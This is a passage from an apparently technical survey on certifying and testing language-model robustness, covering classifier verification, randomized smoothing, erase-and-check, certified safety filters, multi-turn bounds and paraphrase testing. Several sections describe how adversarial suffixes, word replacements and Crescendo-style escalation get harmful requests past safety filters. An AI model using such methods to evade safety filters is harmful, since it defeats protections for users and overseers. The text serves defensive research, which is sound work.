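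These hardness results are about the worst case, and trained models may be easier to verify. For every attention head of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, Ataei's bounds were tighter than linear ones, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But each bound covers only one of the model's 144 heads. Ataei points out that when nobody knows how loose a bound is, a weak result could be due to either a fragile model or a poor verifier.

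Chaudhary and colleagues add that verification is hard in practice because verifiers need a model's weights, which companies don't share for their most advanced models, and because each new architecture needs its own bounds. They conclude that statistical certification offers the strongest guarantees attainable for real-world deployments. That seems right for large chatbots, but it doesn't rule out proofs about smaller parts of a system.

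A proof about a classifier also covers much less computation than a chatbot performs. The transformers that Liu and colleagues verified read a text once and output one label, while a chatbot runs again for every token of its response. A later section covers exact search over those responses. Randomized smoothing, the subject of the next section, has been applied to models with about a billion parameters, but its guarantee is statistical and applies to a modified version of the model.

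To make verification manageable, Casadio and colleagues suggest verifying a small classifier and putting it in front of the chatbot. If the classifier recognizes a question about the chatbot's identity, the system can give a fixed, rule-based reply. However, the classifier takes sentence embeddings as input rather than text, and the proof doesn't cover the separate language model that computes them.

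### The embedding gap

A verifier works with points in an embedding space, but users send sentences. The embedding model assigns a point to every sentence, but most points don't correspond to any sentence, and the model can't be run backward to list the sentences in a region. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. They also use the term when the embedding model places sentences with different meanings close together.

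The gap is less of a problem when the region is built from a list. If a box contains the embeddings of all 390,625 wordings, a proof for the whole box covers every wording. The box also contains points that match no wording, but these only make the proof harder to find. A box of fixed size around a single sentence isn't built from such a list. Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their work that a small region around a word's embedding may contain few meaningful words.

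Casadio and colleagues propose three measures:

- **Verifiability** is the share of regions for which the verifier finds a proof.
- **Generalizability** is the share of new, reworded sentences that fall inside the regions.
- **Embedding error** is the share of regions that contain a sentence of the wrong class.

The first two tend to conflict. The cubes from the first section were 0.01 wide, and fewer than 2% of reworded questions fell inside them. Making each side ten times as long raises that figure to 38%, but in 30 dimensions it also multiplies the volume by 10^30, and almost all the proofs fail.

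Regions built from rewordings did better. For a question such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", Casadio and colleagues made six variants by deleting a word, repeating one, swapping the word order and so on. They then drew the smallest box around all seven embeddings, after rotating the axes to fit the data more closely. These boxes have about the same volume as the larger cubes, but a better shape:

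| Regions around identity questions | Regions proved | Reworded questions inside |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes 0.01 wide | 88.67% (ERAN) | 1.95% |
| Cubes 0.1 wide | 1.79% (Marabou) | 38.47% |
| Boxes around reworded questions | 11.69% (Marabou) | 47.67% |
| The same boxes, after robust training | 45.12% (Marabou) | 47.67% |
| One large box | 0% (ERAN) | 50.91% |

Robust training searches each box for the point where the network does worst and trains the network to classify that point correctly. Simply adding the reworded questions to the training data didn't help. After that training, Marabou proved the property for 11.30% of the boxes.

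The last column makes the results look better than they are. It counts questions inside any region, including regions without a proof. The test questions also came from the same kinds of edits that Casadio and colleagues used to build the boxes, so a user's own wording might fall inside a box less often.

A second experiment counted only the proved boxes. It added rewordings by the chatbot Vicuna and removed those whose embeddings were too far from the original's. After robust training, Marabou proved 21.89% of the boxes around identity questions, and the proved boxes contained 21.65% of the reworded questions. For medical questions, it proved 73.47% of the boxes, and these contained 70.6% of the rewordings. Larger embedding models did worse. When a model with 2.7 billion parameters replaced one with 22 million, the share of medical rewordings in proved boxes dropped to 25.48%.

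Even in the best case for identity questions, nearly four in five reworded questions had no proof. The classifier may still have recognized many of them, but only ordinary testing can show that.

A proved region can also contain sentences that don't belong there. One of the boxes around identity questions contained "You a chump", which isn't a question about identity. The proof is still valid, but it shows only that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box, not that the answer is right for every sentence in it. Some errors may come from the rewordings themselves. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings from the robot dataset before any filtering. One judged that 20% no longer had the right label, and the other judged that 24% didn't.

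In the second experiment, Casadio and colleagues found wrong-class sentences in three of the 3,400 boxes around identity questions, an embedding error of 0.09%. But they had proofs for only about 744 of those boxes, so the rate among proved boxes is closer to 0.4%. They found no errors in the medical boxes. These figures depend on which sentences they tested.

The harm from an embedding error depends on how the region is used. If a filter wrongly treats "You a chump" as a question about identity, the user gets an unnecessary disclosure. If a developer instead relies on a proof that a region contains only safe requests, the system would treat a dangerous request mistakenly embedded there as proven safe and let it through.

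## How does randomized smoothing turn samples into a guarantee over a region?

When a detector's score can change only at a limited rate as the input changes, one test can establish its answer for a whole region around that input. Large networks rarely have a useful limit on this rate, but randomized smoothing creates one by changing the model. The developer makes many randomly altered copies of each input, runs the original model, called the base model, on every copy, and takes the majority or average of the answers. The resulting system is called the smoothed model. The method only has to run the base model, so it works without access to the weights and on models of any size.

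The limit comes from overlap between the copies. Suppose each copy hides some of the words in a sentence. Two sentences that differ in one word produce identical copies whenever that word is hidden, and the base model gives identical copies the same answer. If this happens for 80% of the copies, the shares of "yes" votes for the two sentences can differ by at most 20 percentage points. So if one sentence gets 75% "yes" votes, the other must get at least 55%, and the majority vote is "yes" for both. The same reasoning applies to every sentence with that much overlap, without the tester having to run any of them, so samples taken around one input can support a claim about a region.

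### From pixels to synonyms

The best-known version comes from image recognition. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a share p of the noisy copies gets the right answer, the share for any image at distance d is at least

**Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ).**

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The right answer keeps its majority as long as this expression is above one half, so the certified radius is

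**R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).**

With σ = 0.5, a 90% share of the votes gives a radius of 0.64 and a 99% share gives 1.16. Doubling σ doubles the radius for the same share, but it also makes the image harder to recognize, which lowers the share.

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so most text versions change whole words. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces each word with a random choice from a list of its synonyms, which includes the word itself. In the robot question from the first section, if the five options for each changeable word share the same list, all 390,625 wordings produce the same copies with the same probabilities. The overlap is 100%, so the smoothed detector must give every wording the same answer.

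The tester then only needs to find out which answer has the majority. Five random copies that all get a "yes" are enough for 95% confidence, because this would happen at most about 3% of the time if "yes" had no majority. In the second section, ruling out even one misread sentence by the base detector took 1.17 million draws. Here, the base detector could still misread almost half of the wordings, but the smoothed detector avoids those errors by ignoring which option the user picked.

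In real synonym lists, a word and its replacement may share only some of their synonyms. If they share four of five, the overlap for that word is 80%. Three such changes leave an overlap of 0.8³ = 51%, and four leave 41%. Below 50%, even a unanimous vote for the original sentence doesn't guarantee a majority for the changed one.

### Hiding words

Zeng and colleagues (2021) drop the synonym lists, so the attacker may replace a word with anything. Their method, RanMASK, instead masks all but a fixed number of randomly chosen words before passing the text to the classifier.

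Take a sentence of 20 words in which an attacker may change any 2. If each copy keeps 2 words, the probability that it shows neither of the changed words is

**C(18, 2) / C(20, 2) = 153 / 190 = 0.805.**

The other 19.5% of copies show at least one changed word. In the worst case, the model labels all of these copies correctly before the change and incorrectly after it. With two possible labels, the model must therefore label more than 50% + 19.5% = 69.5% of the original sentence's copies correctly for the guarantee to hold.

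If each copy keeps 6 words, the overlap falls to C(18, 6) / C(20, 6) = 0.479. Even a unanimous vote could then drop to 47.9%, so no certificate is possible.

| Words kept out of 20 | Overlap after 2 changes | Votes needed to certify 2 changes | Most changes a unanimous vote can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | over 60.0% | 9 |
| 2 | 80.5% | over 69.5% | 5 |
| 4 | 63.2% | over 86.8% | 2 |
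| 5 | 55.3% | over 94.7% | 2 |
| 6 | 47.9% | impossible | 1 |

The tester estimates the right answer's share of the votes from a sample and uses the lower end of a Clopper-Pearson interval. If 740 of 1,000 copies get the right answer, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 71%, which is enough for the guarantee when each copy keeps 2 words. With 710 right answers, it is about 68%, which is too low. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 475 billion ways to change exactly two words of the sentence, and a guarantee from those 1,000 runs covers all of them.

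Masking makes the classifier less accurate, because two words out of 20 often give it little information. The robot question has 12 words, and only 32% of its two-word copies contain "real" or "person". A detector would have to get most of its votes from pairs such as "please" and "with". Showing more words would help it recognize the question, but would also shrink the region that a certificate can cover. Masking can't cover the 390,625 wordings, since they can differ in eight of the twelve words. Even if each copy kept a single word, the overlap would be only 4/12, or 33%.

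The certificate also covers only the exact vote over all possible copies, while a deployed system has to sample some copies of each message. If the right answer has 51% of the exact vote for some changed sentence, it will fail to win a majority in a sample of 1,000 copies about a quarter of the time. If the developer deploys the base model because smoothing is too slow, the certificate does not apply.

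### Filling the gaps

A later method, SelfDenoise (Ji et al., 2024), tries to make the altered copies easier to read by having a language model fill in the masks before the classifier votes. Text-CRS (Zhang et al., 2024) extends certificates to inserted, deleted and reordered words.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, combine several such steps. A language model first removes the less important words from the input. The system then hides random words and fills the gaps with synonyms, which is faster than asking a language model for replacements. It groups the resulting copies by meaning, using their embeddings, and counts only the votes from the largest group. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the base model and 1,000 copies per input, the average certified radii were:

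| Method | Movie reviews (SST-2) | News topics (AG News) | Math word problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 words | 2.78 words | 0.80 words |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 words | 3.08 words | 0.92 words |
| CluCERT | 1.58 words | 3.51 words | 1.16 words |

CluCERT did best on all three tasks, but its radii are better read as estimates than as guarantees. Their formula includes a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that measures how much the votes can change among copies that show a changed word. The worked example above used the safe value, γ = 1. Wang and colleagues instead set γ to the winning answer's overall share of the votes, which lowers the share needed in that example from 69.5% to 62.1%.

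The approximation assumes the classifier is right equally often whether or not a copy shows the words the attacker changes. But an attacker would change the words that matter most, and the classifier is probably right more often than average on copies that show those words. In the robot question, copies that show "real" or "person" would get more "yes" votes than copies that show "please" and "with". The approximation is therefore likely to overstate robustness in the cases that a worst-case guarantee has to cover.

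The overlap argument also requires a hidden word to have no effect on the copy, but changing that word can still affect the copy when the system fills the gap with a synonym. The grouping step creates a similar problem, because even when two inputs produce the same copy, whether its vote counts depends on the other copies made from each input. The radius is measured in changes to the shortened text, but a change to the full text could alter which words the language model removes.

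### Erase-and-check

A safety filter in front of a chatbot mostly needs protection against harmful requests made to look safe, because attackers have little reason to make harmless requests look harmful. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this asymmetry to get a guarantee without a majority vote.

Suppose an attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. The erase-and-check procedure runs a filter on the message as received, then with the last token erased, then with the last two erased, and so on up to 20. If the filter flags any of these 21 versions as harmful, the procedure blocks the message. If the attacker added seven tokens, the version with seven tokens erased is the original prompt. The procedure therefore blocks the attack whenever the filter would have blocked the original, no matter which seven tokens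 the attacker chose. The 21 checks cover all of the roughly 10^94 possible 20-token endings counted in the third section.

This makes the guarantee easy to measure, because the tester only has to run the filter on harmful prompts with no attack added. Kumar and colleagues prompted Llama 2 to act as a filter, and it recognized 92% of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. They also trained DistilBERT for the task, and it recognized all 120 harmful requests they had held back for testing. Without erasing, a 20-token attack got every harmful prompt past the DistilBERT filter.

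The result combines set-based and sample-based coverage. For each harmful prompt that the filter recognizes, the guarantee covers every possible ending of up to 20 tokens. The share of harmful prompts that the filter recognizes is estimated from a sample. Even if the 120 test prompts were a random sample of harmful requests, the filter could miss up to 2.5% of such requests, at 95% confidence. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the training prompts, so real requests may be harder to recognize.

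The number of checks depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. If they form one block anywhere in the message, the procedure has to try erasing every block. If they can be scattered, it has to try every subset. For a message of 30 tokens, the counts are:

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Most tokens added | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 411 |
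| Scattered | 3 | 4,526 |
| Scattered | 6 | 768,212 |
| Scattered | 20 | about 1.05 billion |

With DistilBERT, checking a harmless prompt against one inserted block of up to 30 tokens took at most about 0.3 seconds. Checking against scattered tokens took an average of 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. For suffix attacks, checking a random 30% of the versions still caught more than 90% of attacked prompts in tests, but the guarantee no longer holds because the sample may miss the version with exactly the attack suffix erased.

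More checks also mean more chances for a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless message, 21 checks would block about 2% of them and 411 checks would block 34%. Real checks are far from independent because the versions of a message are so similar. DistilBERT, which was trained on data that included shortened versions of harmless prompts, still passed at least 98% of harmless prompts when the procedure erased up to 30 tokens from the end or from one block. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy fell faster when the procedure checked blocks anywhere in the message.

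The guarantee covers only tokens added to the request. It doesn't cover an attacker who replaces a word, because erasing tokens can't restore the original word.

### Certified radii for smoothed safety filters

Smoothing a safety filter can give a guarantee that covers prompts with replaced words. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) builds such filters from detectors, which are language models asked to label a request as safe or unsafe. One version hides each token with a fixed probability, and another swaps tokens for random ones from the vocabulary. A second model then tries to repair the text before the detector labels it. A prompt's score is the share of its altered copies labeled unsafe, and the filter blocks the prompt if the score reaches a threshold.

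To find the lowest score that an attacked prompt could have, Chen and colleagues look for the worst detector that fits the test results. This is a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose items that reach a fixed total weight with the lowest total value. Each possible copy is an item. Its weight is the probability that the original prompt produces it, and its value is the probability that the attacked prompt does. The total weight must equal the original prompt's score, and the lowest possible total value is the attacked prompt's guaranteed minimum score. The problem is solved by taking the items with the lowest value per unit of weight first.

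For masking, this is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the system hides each token with probability 10% and the attacker replaces two tokens. Both of those positions are hidden in 1% of the copies, and these copies look the same before and after the attack. The other 99% show at least one token that the attacked prompt no longer contains, so they cost nothing. If the original prompt scores 99.9%, the free copies account for 99 points. The remaining 0.9 points have to come from the shared copies at full cost, so the attacked prompt scores at least 0.9%. In general, if the system hides tokens with probability q and the attacker replaces d of them,

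**guaranteed score = original score − (1 − q^d),**

or zero if this is negative. The same procedure, applied to normal noise, gives the formula of Cohen and colleagues. It is also the best possible bound for anyone who knows only the original prompt's score. A better one would need more information about the detector.

A guaranteed score of 0.9% is useless if the filter needs a majority of unsafe labels before it blocks a prompt. Chen and colleagues therefore set the threshold at 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the filter blocks a prompt if about 46 in a million copies look unsafe. Even then, the certified radius depends on very small differences in the original score:

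| Original prompt's score | Certified radius, 10% of tokens hidden | Certified radius, 25% of tokens hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 tokens | 1 token |
| 99% | 1 token | 3 tokens |
| 99.9% | 2 tokens | 4 tokens |
| 99.99% | 3 tokens | 6 tokens |

This is why they drew a million copies of each prompt. Computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end GPUs. On 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a GPT-4o detector with random token swaps had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. Each certificate has 99% confidence for its own prompt, so if the errors were independent, the chance that all 50 bounds hold could be as low as 61%.

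The other main result is an average radius of 6.41 tokens for a Llama-3-8B detector in a setting meant to resemble suffix attacks. The system leaves the first ten tokens of the prompt unchanged, adds 20 copies of a padding string to the end, and randomly replaces tokens in everything after the first ten. The radius counts replacements within that stretch of text, so an attacker who instead adds six tokens to the end of a prompt could still get past the detector.

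Using the low threshold would take a lot of computation. If a prompt's score is exactly at the threshold, about one in 22,000 of its copies would be labeled unsafe. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one such copy, the filter would have to repair and label about 65,000 copies. If a single unsafe label were enough to block the message, the filter would also block a harmless prompt with a score of one in 100,000 almost half the time.

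Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by drawing 100,000 copies of each prompt in a set of ordinary chatbot prompts. When none of a prompt's copies looked unsafe, the 99% confidence upper bound on its score was 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. But they used the same prompts to set the threshold, so this doesn't show how often the filter would block harmless messages in general. A higher threshold would be more practical, but the guarantee quickly shrinks. In a comparison of several detectors, raising the threshold to 1% cut the average radius from about 1.6 tokens to between 0.8 and 0.9, and raising it to 10% cut the radius to zero.

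The method could in principle certify a chatbot's responses instead of a filter's labels, with a judge deciding whether each response is safe. But if the system hides 10% of tokens and the attacker replaces two, the best possible guarantee is that the chatbot responds safely at least 1% of the time. A filter can act on a signal that weak by blocking the prompt, but a 1% guarantee is too low to be useful for a chatbot's responses.

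These guarantees are weak, but ordinary tests can be worse. Chen and colleagues found that strong attacks defeated most of the non-random defenses they tried. A certificate holds against every attack within its radius, including those not yet invented.

### Edits counted in words, not meaning

For short requests, a certified radius much larger than two tokens would be wrong, because it would include some harmless requests that a good filter should let through. Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens of each AdvBench request someone would have to change to remove its harmful meaning. By their estimate, the meaning could survive any change of up to 2.12 tokens on average, slightly more than the certified 2.02.

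When GPT-4o repaired the masked text, the average radius with a Llama-3-8B detector rose to 2.76 tokens. GPT-4o can fill in a harmful request from its context even when the words that made it harmful are gone. The certificate is still valid, but it may guarantee that the filter blocks some harmless requests.

For longer prompts, the certified radius can be smaller than the number of tokens that can change without losing the request's meaning. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, their estimate of that number rose to 14.60, but the certified radius with random swaps and 25% noise was only 6.62.

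The robot question shows that the number of changed words is a poor measure of change in meaning. The first section's "are you a nice person?" and "are you a nice robot?" differ in one word but have different labels. A certificate with a radius of one word around either sentence guarantees that the detector gives both the same label. Users who type "Is this a bot?" or "Am I talking to a human?" want much the same information, but the two questions share only the word "a", in different positions, so no certificate with a small radius around one would reach the other. A radius that counts replacements also covers only sentences of the same length, so it excludes the same question with "so" added at the start.

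Erase-and-check has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues give the example of adding "Do not answer this" to a request for bomb-making instructions, which arguably makes the whole message harmless. Erase-and-check would still block it, because one of the shortened versions is the original request. In Chen and colleagues' own suffix setting, the certified radius becomes infinite when the system replaces every token after the first ten, because nothing after those ten can then affect the filter's decision.

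### Conversations

All of these certificates cover a single message. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to extend them to conversations in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. The simplest approach is to multiply the lower bounds for each turn. If every turn is safe with probability at least 95%, whatever the attacker does, then the probability that ten turns are all safe is at least 0.95^10, or about 60%. For fifty turns, the lower bound is about 8%.

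Liu and colleagues look for a higher bound by sorting conversations into groups with similar embeddings. They assign a worst-case probability of a safe turn to each group and to each move between groups. In their example, multiplying a 90% worst case over 20 turns gives 12%. If 17 turns stay within a group at 98% and three move between groups at 70%, the bound is 0.98^17 × 0.7^3 = 24%. The full method searches for the path through the groups with the lowest bound. It also uses an estimate of how often a conversation stays about as far from unsafe territory as it was a turn earlier.

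The table compares some of their bounds with the share of conversations that stayed safe in a test with gradually escalating requests:

| Model | Certified, 5 turns | Measured, 5 turns | Certified, 10 turns | Measured, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 78% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 74% | 28% | 58% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 36% | 55% | 13% | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 28% | 46% | 8% | 30% |

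These guarantees are weak even when taken at face value. For GPT-4o, the bound allows up to 45% of five-turn conversations to fail. There are also good reasons to doubt the guarantees.

The formulas need the worst case over every conversation in a group and every message the attacker may send. Liu and colleagues estimate these worst cases from the share of 100 samples per group that stay safe, which measures an average. At each turn, the attacker may make up to five character edits to a reference message, and a message of 50 letters has about 2 × 10^13 ways to replace exactly five of them. If a few of those misspellings always caused a failure, 100 random samples would almost certainly miss them, and the true worst-case safety rate would be zero. Single-message smoothing deals with this by using the overlap between copies, which a plain average doesn't use.

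The groups are another weak point. The proof holds only if they cover every safe state that a conversation can reach, but Liu and colleagues built them from 500 harmless chats. They also sized each group to include only 90% of the chats assigned to it, so about a tenth of the harmless chats were left outside. An attacker's conversation is even more likely to fall outside every group. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may miss such conversations.

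The judge also relies on refusal phrases and a list of unsafe keywords, so it could miss a harmful response that contains neither. Replacing it with a trained classifier only changed the five-turn bound for Llama-2 from 36% to 33%, but the similar results don't show that either judge is right.

The certified region leaves out the main danger in long conversations. The test in the table imitates Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and gradually leads the model toward a harmful one. Liu and colleagues say that their certificate covers only small character edits, not Crescendo. They still suggest that the results may extend further, because measured safety stayed above the bounds. But their version of the attack follows fixed templates, while the original adapts to the model's responses. They also say that the original succeeds almost every time in fewer than ten turns against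 commercial models. If that is true of GPT-4o, its chance of staying safe for ten turns against such an attacker is far below 32%.

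## What does testing paraphrases of a prompt cover?

A certified radius is measured in changed words, but users need a model that understands a question however they word it. In paraphrase testing, a person or a language model rewords a prompt while keeping its meaning, and the tester gives each version to the model being tested and checks the answers.

A prompt's paraphrase neighborhood is the set of all wordings that keep its meaning. Ideally, the tester would show that the model gets every one right, which would be a set-based claim. But nobody can list a whole neighborhood. Even the 390,625 wordings of the robot question share one sentence structure, and people can ask the same thing in many others. The tester has only a few wordings from some generator, which are a sample from whatever distribution the generator follows.

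A single rewording that keeps the prompt's meaning but gets a wrong answer still refutes the set-based claim, no matter how the tester found it. A run of correct answers is much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

### What five paraphrases can detect

Suppose the detector fails on 1% of the wordings that a generator produces. The chance that k independent paraphrases include at least one failure is

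**1 − 0.99^k.**

Five paraphrases reveal the problem only 4.9% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it takes 299:

| Share of wordings that fail | Chance that 5 paraphrases reveal it | Chance that 20 reveal it | Paraphrases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2,995 |

Five correct answers rule out only failing shares above 45%, at 95% confidence.

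Testing more questions improves the estimate of the average failure rate, but it doesn't improve coverage of any one question's paraphrases. If a model fails on 1% of the wordings of each of 1,000 questions, testing five paraphrases per question will turn up about 50 failures, spread over about 49 questions. That is enough to estimate the overall failure rate fairly well, but the other roughly 951 questions have the same weakness and show no failures in the test.

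### Five scores and what they support

Researchers summarize paraphrase tests with several scores. To see how they differ, take two models that each answer 80% of reworded questions correctly. The steady model gets every wording right for 80% of questions and every wording wrong for the rest. The erratic model has an independent 80% chance of being right on each wording. With five wordings per question, they would score:

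| Score | How to compute it | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | share of all wordings answered correctly | 80% | 80% |
| Worst of five | share of questions with all five wordings right | 80% | 33% |
| Best of five | share of questions with at least one wording right | 80% | 99.97% |
| Spread | standard deviation of the results (0 or 1) within a question, averaged over questions | 0 | 0.29 |
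| Consistency | share of questions where all five results agree | 100% | 33% |

Mean accuracy supports a sample-based claim about the wordings that the generator tends to produce. Spread shows how much the result depends on which of those wordings a user picks. Best of five is evidence of capability, because it shows that some wording gets the right answer. Consistency measures only agreement, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect score.

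The worst score among five paraphrases comes closest to the set-based claim. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) recommends using the worst prompt's score to gauge the lower bound of a model's performance. But the measured score is an upper bound on the worst score in the whole neighborhood, because an untested wording could score lower.

A worst-of-k score also falls as k grows, because adding a wording can only turn passes into failures. The erratic model scores 33% with five wordings, 11% with ten and 1.2% with twenty. A better model, right on 90% of wordings, would score 12% with twenty, so it would look worse than the erratic model tested with five. Consistency has the same problem, and best-of-k scores rise with k, so scores can't be compared across different values of k.

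### Stable averages, unstable answers

In 2019, before today's chatbots, Gan and Ng reported that rewording reading-comprehension questions lowered accuracy. Sclar and colleagues later found that trivial format changes could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 points, as Faghih, Cheng and colleagues recount in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026).

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the recent benchmark studies. It used GPT-4o mini to write five rewordings of each of 52,935 multiple-choice questions, then tested 34 models on them. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 28 of the 34 models scored lower on the rewordings than on the original questions. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. But the average model gave at least two different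 answers across the original and its five rewordings for 15–30% of questions.

The study also shows why consistency is a poor measure of correctness. Consistency and accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.51) among models with up to 15 billion parameters, but positively correlated (0.79) among larger models. Four of the weakest models had identical scores, to two decimals, on all six benchmarks, as would happen if they always picked the same option number.

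Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models and found the same mix of stable averages and unstable answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they scored GPT-3.5 by its most frequent verdict across the wordings of each question. Its accuracy was only half a point higher than on the original wordings, yet the verdict varied with the wording for 31% of the questions. Across all models and benchmarks, that share reached 47%. The models ran without random sampling, so random token choice doesn't explain the changes.

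*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025), another benchmark of reworded questions, uses three wordings of each question: the original, one by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It measures spread across the wordings on a logarithmic scale, where each additional point means the standard deviation is halved. On math questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.16 (a standard deviation of 0.03) and Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.92 (0.26). Mistral-7B scored higher than Llama, at 2.73, although it answered only 34% of the questions correctly and Llama answered 74%.

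Choi's benchmark includes a question only if Llama-3.1-8B reliably got just one or two of its three wordings right. This suits a search for weak spots, but the scores don't show how often wording matters on ordinary questions. The selection also complicates Choi's finding that extra training made Llama more consistent. Almost any retraining would change which questions the model is inconsistent on, so some improvement on questions chosen for the old model's inconsistencies could appear even if the new model were no more consistent overall.

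Many multiple-choice tests pick the option whose text the model considers most probable, so an unfamiliar phrasing can make a model miss a fact that it knows. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) address this in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* with *ParaEval*, a scoring method that rewords every answer option and keeps each option's highest-scoring version. They trained English and Spanish models on the same documents, one set translated from the other. As the number of wordings per option rose from 1 to 13, the gap between the smallest English and Spanish models on an easy science test fell from 2.3 points to 0.5. Taking the best wording makes sense for measuring knowledge but not for testing safety, since a chatbot that refuses one wording of a dangerous request may comply with another.

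*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each, or 132,000 in all. A language model scored the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had less spread between versions, and spread accounted for 70% of the variation in the averages. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but there are simpler explanations. One bad response in a group of 11 both lowers the average and raises the spread. The scoring model also saw all 11 responses together and was told to use the full scale and to give different scores even for subtle differences.

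The 11 versions also don't form a paraphrase neighborhood, because only two of the ten rewritten versions are plain paraphrases. The others add irrelevant background, change the tone, insert typos, or make the request vaguer with words like "roughly". A response that follows a vaguer request may deserve a different score, so some of the spread could come from a model doing what the prompt asked.

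### Who writes the paraphrases

All the arithmetic above depends on the generator. The 1% in the first example is a share of the wordings the generator produces, and more draws won't turn up a wording it never produces. For example, a language model asked for a careful paraphrase is unlikely to produce "r u an machine", which BERT misread in the first section.

Paraphrases by language models may also be unusually easy. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in several ways, and GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. The table shows how many points of accuracy the most damaging alteration of each type cost, averaged over the benchmarks:

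| Model | Paraphrases by GPT-4o | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 9.4 |

Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations for the small effect of paraphrases on most models. The models may be robust to rewording, or GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into standard language that other models handle well. Results from human rewrites point toward the second explanation. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, human rewrites lowered accuracy far more than it varied between repeated runs.

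A tester can also train a generator to find failures. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes one that learned to paraphrase simple factual questions so that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, gets them wrong. Its paraphrases also caused errors in larger models and on other sets of questions. The larger models failed less often on any single paraphrase, but still had worst-case failures. Such a generator is better for refuting a set-based claim, but like the error-seeking selection method in the second section, it gives a poor estimate of the ordinary failure rate.

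Anyone who reports "accuracy under paraphrase" should therefore say which kind of generator produced the paraphrases. Whichever kind is used, the worst wording is hard to find. *On the Worst Prompt Performance* found no shortcut for identifying it from either the prompts or the model's behavior.

### When a paraphrase changes the question

A wrong answer to a paraphrase counts against the model only if the paraphrase still asks the same thing. Faghih and colleagues require a paraphrase to ask for exactly the same information. Romanou and colleagues accept an alteration if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to find it. Their standard is easier to check but allows more changes in meaning.

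Faghih and colleagues filter their paraphrases in three steps. They drop any that share 80% or more of their words with the original. A language model then judges whether the two questions ask the same thing, and a separate classifier checks that each implies the other. When people reviewed about 1,250 pairs, agreement was 92–98%, depending on the dataset. Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information, though a language model did most of the judging.

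Lunardi and colleagues still plan to check their rewordings by hand. For now, they infer that the rewordings kept their meaning because models gave more varied answers with each one added. This doesn't follow, because adding a wording never reduces the number of different answers, and the count would rise in the same way if the new wordings asked something else entirely. They also instructed GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments naturally. One of the six benchmarks, HellaSwag, asks models to choose the right ending for an unfinished passage, so a "completed" version could give away the answer or contradict it.

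Small paraphrasing error rates affect worst-of-k scores more than averages. If 5% of paraphrases change the question, the average moves by at most 5 points, but 23% of questions with five paraphrases will have at least one that changes the question. Reviewers judged that at least a fifth of Vicuna's rewordings from the third section had the wrong label. At that rate, about two thirds of questions with five paraphrases would have at least one wrong label.

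This limits how much a tester gains by adding paraphrases. Finding a failure that affects 1% of wordings takes 299 paraphrases. If the generator also changes the meaning 1% of the time, those 299 will contain about three real failures and three invalid questions, and someone has to tell them apart. A stricter filter removes more invalid questions, but it may also remove odd, ungrammatical or very short wordings that a real user would type and the model would handle incorrectly.

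### Wording or chance?

When a model samples its responses, its answers to two paraphrases can differ even if the wording has no effect. Romanou and colleagues took one response per prompt, and they acknowledge that their estimate of wording sensitivity may therefore include some of this randomness.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, separate the two with a permutation test. It works as follows:

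1. Draw several responses to the original prompt and equally many to the changed one.
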